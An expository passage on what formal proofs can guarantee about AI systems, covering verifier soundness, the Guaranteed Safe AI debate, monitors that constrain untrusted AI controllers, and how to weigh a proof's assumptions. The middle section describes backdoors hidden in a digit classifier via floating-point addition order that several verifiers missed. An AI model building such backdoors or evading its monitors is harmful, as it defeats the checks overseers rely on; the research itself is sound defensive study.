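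Experiments cannot establish all of the theorem's premises. Hensen and colleagues had to assume that their generators produced the random settings when they appeared to. If something in the distant past had determined both the settings and the measurement results, S could exceed 2 without any influence between the laboratories. The data exclude theories in which the settings were fixed up to 690 nanoseconds before they were recorded, but not those in which they were fixed a year before. Experimenters can use different sources of randomness, including human choices, but they cannot prove that any source is independent of everything earlier. They also have to assume that a result is final once the electronics have recorded it, because if it became definite only later, a signal would have had time to travel between the laboratories.

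Someone who grants both assumptions still has to decide which of the theorem's other premises to give up. Bohm's theory, for example, is compatible with the Delft result. It keeps determinism but allows a measurement in one place to affect a distant particle instantly.

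## Could proofs guarantee how an AI system behaves in the world?

A Bell test supports a conclusion about two devices even if nobody knows what is inside them. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, presents the opposite problem. It is a long formula containing many numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training. They can read every weight and prove theorems about the formula, but they cannot determine from this what will happen when somebody puts the network in a car.

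A common theorem of this kind concerns a *classifier*, a network that sorts inputs into categories. For an image x, it computes a score fᵢ(x) for each category i and picks the category with the highest score. Suppose it assigns a particular image x₀ to category k. The theorem is then that

fₖ(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every category i and every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε.

There are far too many such images to try, so verifiers, the programs that look for these proofs, often calculate with ranges. Suppose category k leads another category by 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lead is then at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, whatever the exact values. A verifier calculates such ranges for each layer of the network in turn. The ranges can be wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove a true statement, but a sound verifier never certifies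 a false statement about the formula.

Suppose x₀ is a photograph of a stop sign, and ε allows each pixel's brightness to change by a tenth of its full range. The theorem covers slight camera noise but not a slight turn of the camera, because shifting the picture by one pixel can change the brightness at the edge of a white letter on the red sign by much more than a tenth. It also does not cover the same sign in fog or half hidden by a lorry. Extending the region to include fog would require a model of how fog changes a picture. The theorem does not establish that k is the right category either. If the network mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign, the same kind of proof can show that it makes this mistake for every nearby image too.

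### Networks that change with the computer

Even within the chosen region, the theorem may be false of the running network, because it assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to construct images that violated a verifier's guarantee. They started from synthetic images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found violations close to unaltered test images.

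Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that more careful arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Computers that do many additions in parallel may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network's output can depend on the hardware, the software library and even chance. A verifier that correctly bounds the exact result may therefore still not bound what the deployed network computes.

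To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each backdoor contains a small sum whose result depends on how the computer adds. The hardest one to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number such as 2⁵³ and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number comes first, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it, and the result is 0. The network classifies digits normally in one case and wrongly in the other. The researchers ran the networks in several computing environments and gave them to eight verifiers, including three versions of one.

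| What triggers the backdoor | Environments in which it was active | Verifier versions that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A precision the verifier does not use | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last column counts every version that certified at least one of 100 test images. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. On one graphics processor, the easiest backdoor was active when the network processed images one at a time, but not when it processed them ten at a time.

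These networks failed because someone designed them to. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so the experiment is mainly a warning about networks from untrusted sources. The hardest backdoor was never active in the environments tested, although an attacker who knew of an environment where it was active could use it. Szász and colleagues also proved that calculating with ranges is sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of additions and the same rounding. Engineers can therefore fix the order and include it in the model. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) investigates another approach, which is to verify the network's program code instead of its formula. Its example is the function SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

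### Guaranteed safe AI

Even if all of these problems were fixed, the theorem would still be about the system's outputs, while people worry about the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to effects by combining three components.

The *world model* has to predict the results of each of the AI system's outputs, including every effect that matters for safety. Where it cannot predict exactly, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few, just as the model of the Arduino board may include states that never occur on the device. For example, it can represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then cover all of them. The *safety specification* has to state precisely which effects are acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide this by collective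 deliberation. The *verifier* has to produce a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it does not.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the possible versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier. World models range from none at all, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels provide strong guarantees, and ordinary testing is near the bottom.

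The guarantee is relative to the world model, and a footnote gives a simple example of what this means. Suppose the specification concerns the next n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the system provably meets the specification in the model, it should do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps, 37 per cent for 1,000 and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. The system may do much better, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. We have to estimate ε from evidence, and evidence from ordinary use may be misleading. If an AI system searches through millions of plans for one that the model classifies as safe, it may well find one that the model misclassifies.

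Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty, as in the example with ε, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. Their second reply is that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose. Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not make them more likely to be true.

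### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such methods would not provide strong guarantees against the main threats from AI in the near term. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments. Nora Ammann, another co-author, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

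Dickson's opening example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. But about half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of it. Omohundro answered that the world has five million bridges, and that engineers build new ones with confidence because they know where their models are valid. If an AI system designed a bridge, a proof checker could confirm that the design follows the engineers' rules.

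Another commenter objected that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. This is a serious objection to the bridge example, because Omohundro wants proofs mainly as a defence against hostile AI. He agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposed proving systems safe against everything a specified class of adversaries can do, which still requires someone to establish that the real adversary belongs to that class.

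Dickson also took the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe pointed out that it may only set a limit on the probability of harm. This correction is fair, but a proved limit of 1 per cent depends on the world model as much as a proved limit of zero does.

Another dispute concerns how much one has to measure. Dickson argued that precise predictions about people would require detailed data about their bodies and brains. In 2024, researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain after years of work, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replied that a model needs such data only to make exact predictions, not to show that some quantity stays below a limit. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its energy

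E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, so its distance x from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). If E is at most 2 joules and k is 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres for ever, wherever it started. Duhem would have liked this result, since it draws a conclusion about all future time from imprecise data. However, it holds only as long as nobody pushes the weight, and nobody has found a comparable quantity for a brain or an electorate.

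The most detailed disagreement is about machines that make DNA. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of proposal requires roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

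Omohundro replied that he had not proposed such a simulation. In his proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. Ammann suggests a more ambitious test that would model whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a test meant to be cautious.

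Proving something about Omohundro's version is far easier because the board decides what is harmful. Ammann's version depends on correct predictions of how proteins interact, and on the assumption that a virus that fails the test for entry cannot harm people. Even if the predictions and the assumption are correct, the test would not detect a gene for a poison or a virus that destroys crops.

The two sides largely agree about harm done with words. Dickson pointed out that a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, and that a chatbot's developers cannot know where its answers will end up. Ammann concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how to build a model of human psychology that errs on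 the side of caution. The easiest way is to assume that people might react to a message in any way, but then it is almost impossible to prove any conversation harmless.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted it would help enough with models and specifications before it became dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with those too, for instance by finding cases missing from a specification. Proofs have since come to take much less work, as the 102-day project on the xv6 kernel shows, and AI may also speed up modelling. That could overcome the shortage of experts, though someone would still have to take the measurements a model needs.

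Finally, Dickson asked how a machine's owner could know that it is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, and admits that the hardware must also be safe from tampering. Authentication can tie a proof to a particular program and to a secret key inside a chip, but it cannot show that nobody has added a circuit. Dickson seems right that strong claims about a physical device also require people to inspect it.

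### Proofs that leave the AI out

A guarantee is much easier to give if it covers only what a device may do, not everything that might follow. Suppose an AI system drives a cart towards a wall. The cart cannot go faster than 4 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, so it can stop within 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres. Every tenth of a second, a simple monitor measures the distance to the wall. If the distance is 4.4 metres or less, the monitor applies the brakes and keeps them on. The cart moves at most 0.4 metres between measurements, so if it starts more than 4.4 metres from the wall, it still has more than 4 metres left when the brakes come on, and it never hits the wall.

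The proof contains no assumptions about the AI, so it holds whether the AI is brilliant, broken or hostile. Ammann describes a more general version of this design, in which an advanced controller may act only as long as a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The proof does assume that the sensor, the speed limit and the brakes work. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart can hit the wall at almost 3 metres per second.

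Several papers from 2026 apply the same idea to AI agents that act through software. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software between the agent and the outside world, treating the AI as a procedure that might request any possible action. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must supply a proof before the system carries out a request, and the assumptions must cover relevant changes that others make in the meantime. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that a system stays in safe states if its monitor controls every action and the system correctly translates people's intentions into logic. The second condition assumes away part of the requirement gap.

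Monitors like these generally have to refuse some harmless actions, because no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and no others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this in the manner of Rice's theorem. The cart's monitor also intervenes unnecessarily when it applies the brakes and the AI was about to do so anyway.

| Claim | What a proof can cover | What people still have to establish |
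|---|---|---|
| The cart never hits the wall | The braking rule | The brakes, sensor and speed limit work as assumed |
| A DNA machine makes only permitted sequences | The software that checks each order | The permitted sequences are safe, and no order avoids the check |
| An AI agent changes no files outside its folder | The software that carries out its requests | The agent has no other access to the disk |
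| A chatbot never misleads anyone | Nothing, until someone defines "mislead" | What the word means and how every reader will react |

Limits of this sort can prevent particular disasters, but an AI system can still do harm within them. An agent confined to its folder but allowed to use the internet might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers a fault in someone else's database. A proof that ruled this out would need a model of that database, including the fault, which nobody has found yet.

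### What ARIA has funded

Since mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a world model and a specification.

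ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop specialised AI for this purpose, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority, according to its *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

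These reasons concern speed and politics. ARIA did not conclude that guarantees about physical systems are impossible, and Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. But the change moved the programme towards the problems where Dickson's objections are weakest, because people can model software far more completely than a body or a society. The change also had a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

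In August 2026, ARIA merged Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that included the Safeguarded AI programme, into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Dalrymple (2023) had set out the original area. ARIA said that the original area's remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

The results ARIA has described so far are mostly groundwork. For example, a team working on the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. By June 2026 the team was working with companies to build and test AI systems, but ARIA had not reported a guarantee for one in operation.

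Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the specifications and assumptions will increasingly be what people have to trust, so part of the programme develops ways for people to examine them. In the current call for proposals, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will then try to break each system.

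## How much confidence should a proof add?

Someone who has read the list of assumptions behind a proof still has to decide how far to trust the system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a calculation for a similar decision. They discuss scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may not be. With X for the catastrophe, A for the claim that the argument is sound and ¬A for its negation, the chance we want is

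P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true.

The formula also works for a proof about a real system, if A is the claim that the proof is valid and all its bridging assumptions are true. Take a verified controller for a pump. Suppose the chance of a serious failure within a year is one in a billion if A is true and one in a hundred if A is false, and that there is one chance in a thousand that A is false. The total is

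0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or one in a hundred thousand. That is ten thousand times the figure in the proof, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The table shows what happens when engineers improve different parts.

| Situation | Failure if all assumptions hold | Some assumption is false | Failure if one is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
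| Stronger theorem | Impossible | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Better evidence for the assumptions | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Mechanical cut-off as a backup | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Better evidence and a cut-off | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The stronger theorem changes the total by only one part in ten thousand, but the original proof may still be very useful. If the same pump would have a one in a hundred chance of failing without a proof, the proof has made it a thousand times safer. But if there were an even chance that some assumption is false, the proof would only have halved the risk.

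### Where do the numbers come from?

Ord and colleagues cite a study of retractions in biomedical journals to support their figure of one in a thousand for the chance that an argument is flawed. The study estimated that journals would retract between one and ten papers in a thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The error rate for machine-checked proofs could be very different. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, doubt that anyone can put reliable probabilities on a proof's assumptions without large amounts of data. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which term matters most than for measuring the risk.

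If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it matters mainly because the true risk could be higher. The estimate has almost no room to fall, unlike an estimate of 50 per cent, which could be wrong by as much in either direction. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times larger. Fallible people therefore cannot justify so small a number with a single argument, though this is no reason to think that the collider is dangerous.

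Ord and colleagues also distinguish between errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory. The physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Checking every line of the calculations by machine would not have revealed either mistake.

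### Ten steps or ten thousand

Calculations do sometimes contain errors, however, and a longer informal argument is more likely to contain one. One safety argument for RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

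The argument did turn out to have a flaw. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was probably true despite the flaw.

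If each step of an argument has an independent one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, an argument of ten thousand steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing a mistake. In a 2005 mailing list message quoted by MIRI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten if the axioms are consistent, because there are "no independent sources of failure". He hoped that an AI system could use such proofs when rewriting its own code, since a million rewrites would probably spoil the system's goals if each had an independent one in a million chance of doing so.

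Yudkowsky is right that deductive steps need not add risk, which is a great advantage over the argument about RHIC. But consistency doesn't quite guarantee that they won't, because a long proof may use more of the proof checker's features and so be more likely to run into a fault in it.

Assumptions, unlike steps, add risk. Other things being equal, a proof with ten thousand steps and three assumptions about the hardware is safer to rely on than one with ten steps and thirty assumptions. A physical assumption can also fail each time the system relies on it. Suppose an AI system proves a million rewrites correct, but a memory error has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting each rewrite as the system stores it. At least one stored rewrite will probably be corrupt.

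### What people learn while proving

The calculation includes only the guarantee a finished proof provides, not what people discover while working on it. Murray and van Oorschot mention Gavin Lowe, who used formal methods to find an attack on a well-known protocol for identifying computers to each other. The protocol's flaw had gone unnoticed for many years. On this view, even an unfinished proof has value, because trying to prove a system correct requires examining it closely.

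A list of assumptions can also help people find faults. When Murray and his colleagues proved seL4's confidentiality theorem in 2012, they warned that it did not cover parts of a processor that the kernel never reads. If the kernel failed to clear such a part when switching between programs, one program could leave a signal there for the next. Within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the type of processor the proof was about. Certain Arm instructions make the processor remember that a program has reserved a memory location, and the kernel was not clearing that record. Researchers then used proofs about a more detailed model of the processor to look for other parts of the same kind.

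Few users could have found that channel by reading the theorem. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 with words such as "unhackable". Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

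They also describe side effects, which are changes people make to a system so that they can prove something about it. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires users to switch off interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. Drivers must then repeatedly check whether each device needs attention. In another example, Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse its two phases separately. Their proof is about the modified protocol, so its guarantee doesn't cover people who use the original. People who adopt the change have to send an extra message.

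Some changes made to a system for a proof may create weaknesses. The scheduler that seL4's developers introduced for the confidentiality proof might let programs communicate through timing, which the proof does not cover. Murray and van Oorschot know of no way to measure how many of the changes made for proofs also stop real attacks. Their examples are a good reason to count such changes among a proof's drawbacks, though they do not show that proofs usually make systems worse.

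Murray and van Oorschot leave open how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions has failed. The theorem no longer logically applies, but parts of its proof may not use the false assumption. For example, seL4's integrity proof does not depend on the absence of timing channels. Engineers could delete the assumption and rerun the proof to see which results it still establishes. For users who want interrupts and only need the kernel to keep programs' memory separate, Murray and van Oorschot expect that a suitable theorem may be contained in the existing one, but as of 2018 nobody had proved it.

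### Testing what the proof leaves out

Tests can support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand, but hardly ever one in a billion. If an assumption fails in one trial in a thousand, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent trials is about 5 per cent, so 3,000 successes are fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand. Equally good evidence for one in a billion would require three billion trials. So it makes sense to use proofs for the part of a system where failures must be extremely rare, and to use tests to check the assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues used tests in this way at the edges of verified systems. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which they will not if an attacker chooses the inputs.

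A second argument for the same conclusion can add more confidence than a longer version of the first. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. They argued first that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then those produced by cosmic rays would already have done the same damage. If that was also wrong, the survival of very dense stars shows that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly do not exist. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed.

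A second argument adds less confidence if it can share a mistake with the first, as two proof checkers can. Suppose each argument has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and a tenth of the errors come from an assumption they share. Then both are wrong about once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent. When engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions failed together too often for anyone to rely on multiplying their failure rates.

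### Watching a machine leave its model

An assumption that passes every test can become false later, for instance when a valve wears out. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, therefore use proofs about machines to derive monitors, which are small programs that check whether a running machine's behaviour still fits the model.

Their running example is a water tank. Let x be the amount of water in it, m the most it can hold and f the net flow into it. A controller measures x and chooses f at least once every ε seconds, and in the model the water then changes at exactly the rate f. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the tank never overflows if the controller always chooses a flow with

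−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

The lower limit is the fastest rate at which the tank can drain, one litre per second. The upper limit keeps the tank from overfilling before the controller next runs.

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, contains 9, and has a controller that runs every 2 seconds. The largest safe flow is (10 − 9) / 2 = 0.5 litres per second. A flow of 0.8 would bring the tank to 10.6 litres by the controller's next run, so if the controller outputs 0.8, the monitor rejects it and drains the tank instead. As with the cart's monitor, nobody has to prove anything about the controller.

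A further monitor tests the model itself by comparing successive measurements. If t seconds have passed, the new amount should be

x(new) = x(old) + f · t.

A tank that holds 5 litres and fills at 0.2 litres per second should hold 5.4 litres after 2 seconds. A reading of 5.5 would mean that another 0.05 litres per second is flowing in, or that the sensor is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a disturbance of this size. The monitor detected it at the next measurement, and draining the tank kept it safe. A monitor that checked only the controller's choices would have missed the disturbance.

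Mitsch and Platzer add a monitor that looks ahead, because by the next measurement it may already be too late to prevent an overflow. If the extra flow can never exceed 0.05 litres per second, the controller may choose a flow of at most 0.45 when the tank contains 9 litres, because after two seconds the tank will then contain at most 9 + 2 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 10 litres. This guarantee depends on the limit of 0.05. They acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real machine can depart from the model without limit, as it might if a pipe burst above the tank.

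The monitors also depend on the sensor. If it always reads half a litre too low, the differences between its readings are still correct, so comparing them doesn't detect the error. With 9 litres in the tank, the sensor reads 8.5, the first condition allows a flow of 0.75, and the tank overflows by half a litre. Using the monitors replaces the assumption that water flows exactly as in the model with weaker assumptions about the sensor, the largest disturbance and the drain.

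In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended this approach to the programs that run on the machine and tested the result on ordinary robots. Safety then depends on whether the robot's physical surroundings behave like the model, which verified monitors check as it moves.

### Putting the argument in writing

Engineers often combine proofs, tests and monitors in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim down into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A safety case for the tank might include these:

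| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tank cannot overflow if the other four claims are true | Machine-checked proof |
| The extra flow never exceeds 0.05 litres per second | Measurements of the pipes and valves |
| The controller runs at least every 2 seconds | Timing tests, and an alarm for late runs |
| The sensor reads correctly | Comparison with a second sensor |
| The drain opens when the monitor needs it | Regular drills |

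If each of the last four claims has at most a one in a thousand chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most four in a thousand, whether or not the errors are independent. The table also makes it easier to see where more evidence is needed.

A safety case can still leave out a claim, such as that nobody will pour in water from a bucket. Its writers usually want permission to run the system, and Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a particular answer tend to find it. The group recommends that a second team try to demonstrate a danger, and that both teams revise their estimates in response to each other. Someone has to pay for that work, and Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to check assumptions.

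### Are theorems worth looking for?

Engineers can measure a water tank as often as they like, but they may not be able to do the same with advanced AI. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to look for theorems when they cannot be sure that the premises will hold.

Supporters argue that tests on present systems may reveal little about more capable systems or the successors they might build. A theorem covers any of these systems that satisfy its premises. This matters most if the first serious failure could be irreversible, because people could not learn from it and try again. MIRI's slogan for such proofs was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and otherwise it definitely won't. The calculation supports the first claim, but the second goes too far because a system without a proof may still be safe.

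Sceptics reply that nobody yet knows which theorem to prove, and that stating it may be harder than proving it. They add that a theorem's premises can fail in ordinary ways. For example, developers train a neural network by changing its weights in steps, but a theorem might treat training as a continuous process. Suppose a weight x should end up at 0. If it changes continuously at the rate −x, as the theorem assumes, it approaches 0 from any starting point. A real training program that takes steps of size s replaces x with x − sx each time. With s = 2.5, a weight that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, moving further from 0 with each step.

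Supporters can answer that the premise was badly chosen. In a better theorem, the weight approaches 0 whenever the step size s is between 0 and 2. They propose starting with weak premises, testing the resulting theorems on real systems, and only then building on them. That is a good answer here, but it depends on someone first noticing that the step size matters.

Many sceptics would rather put the effort into ensuring that people get many attempts, so that they can find mistakes while they are still small. Supporters accept that theorems matter less if this is possible. If it is not, people will also have had little chance to test a theorem's premises, so it is hardest to know whether a theorem applies when it would be most useful.

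Whether a theorem helps depends on how confident we are in its premises compared with its conclusion. If the premises imply that a system is safe, the chance that it is safe is at least as high as the chance that the premises are true. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that a system is safe, and 95 per cent confident of the premises, should become at least 95 per cent confident that it is safe once there is a valid proof. If they were only 50 per cent confident of the premises, the proof would guarantee only a minimum of 50 per cent, which is below the 60 per cent they started with. Developers can check a premise about step size because they set it themselves, but a premise about what a future AI system will try to achieve is much harder to check.
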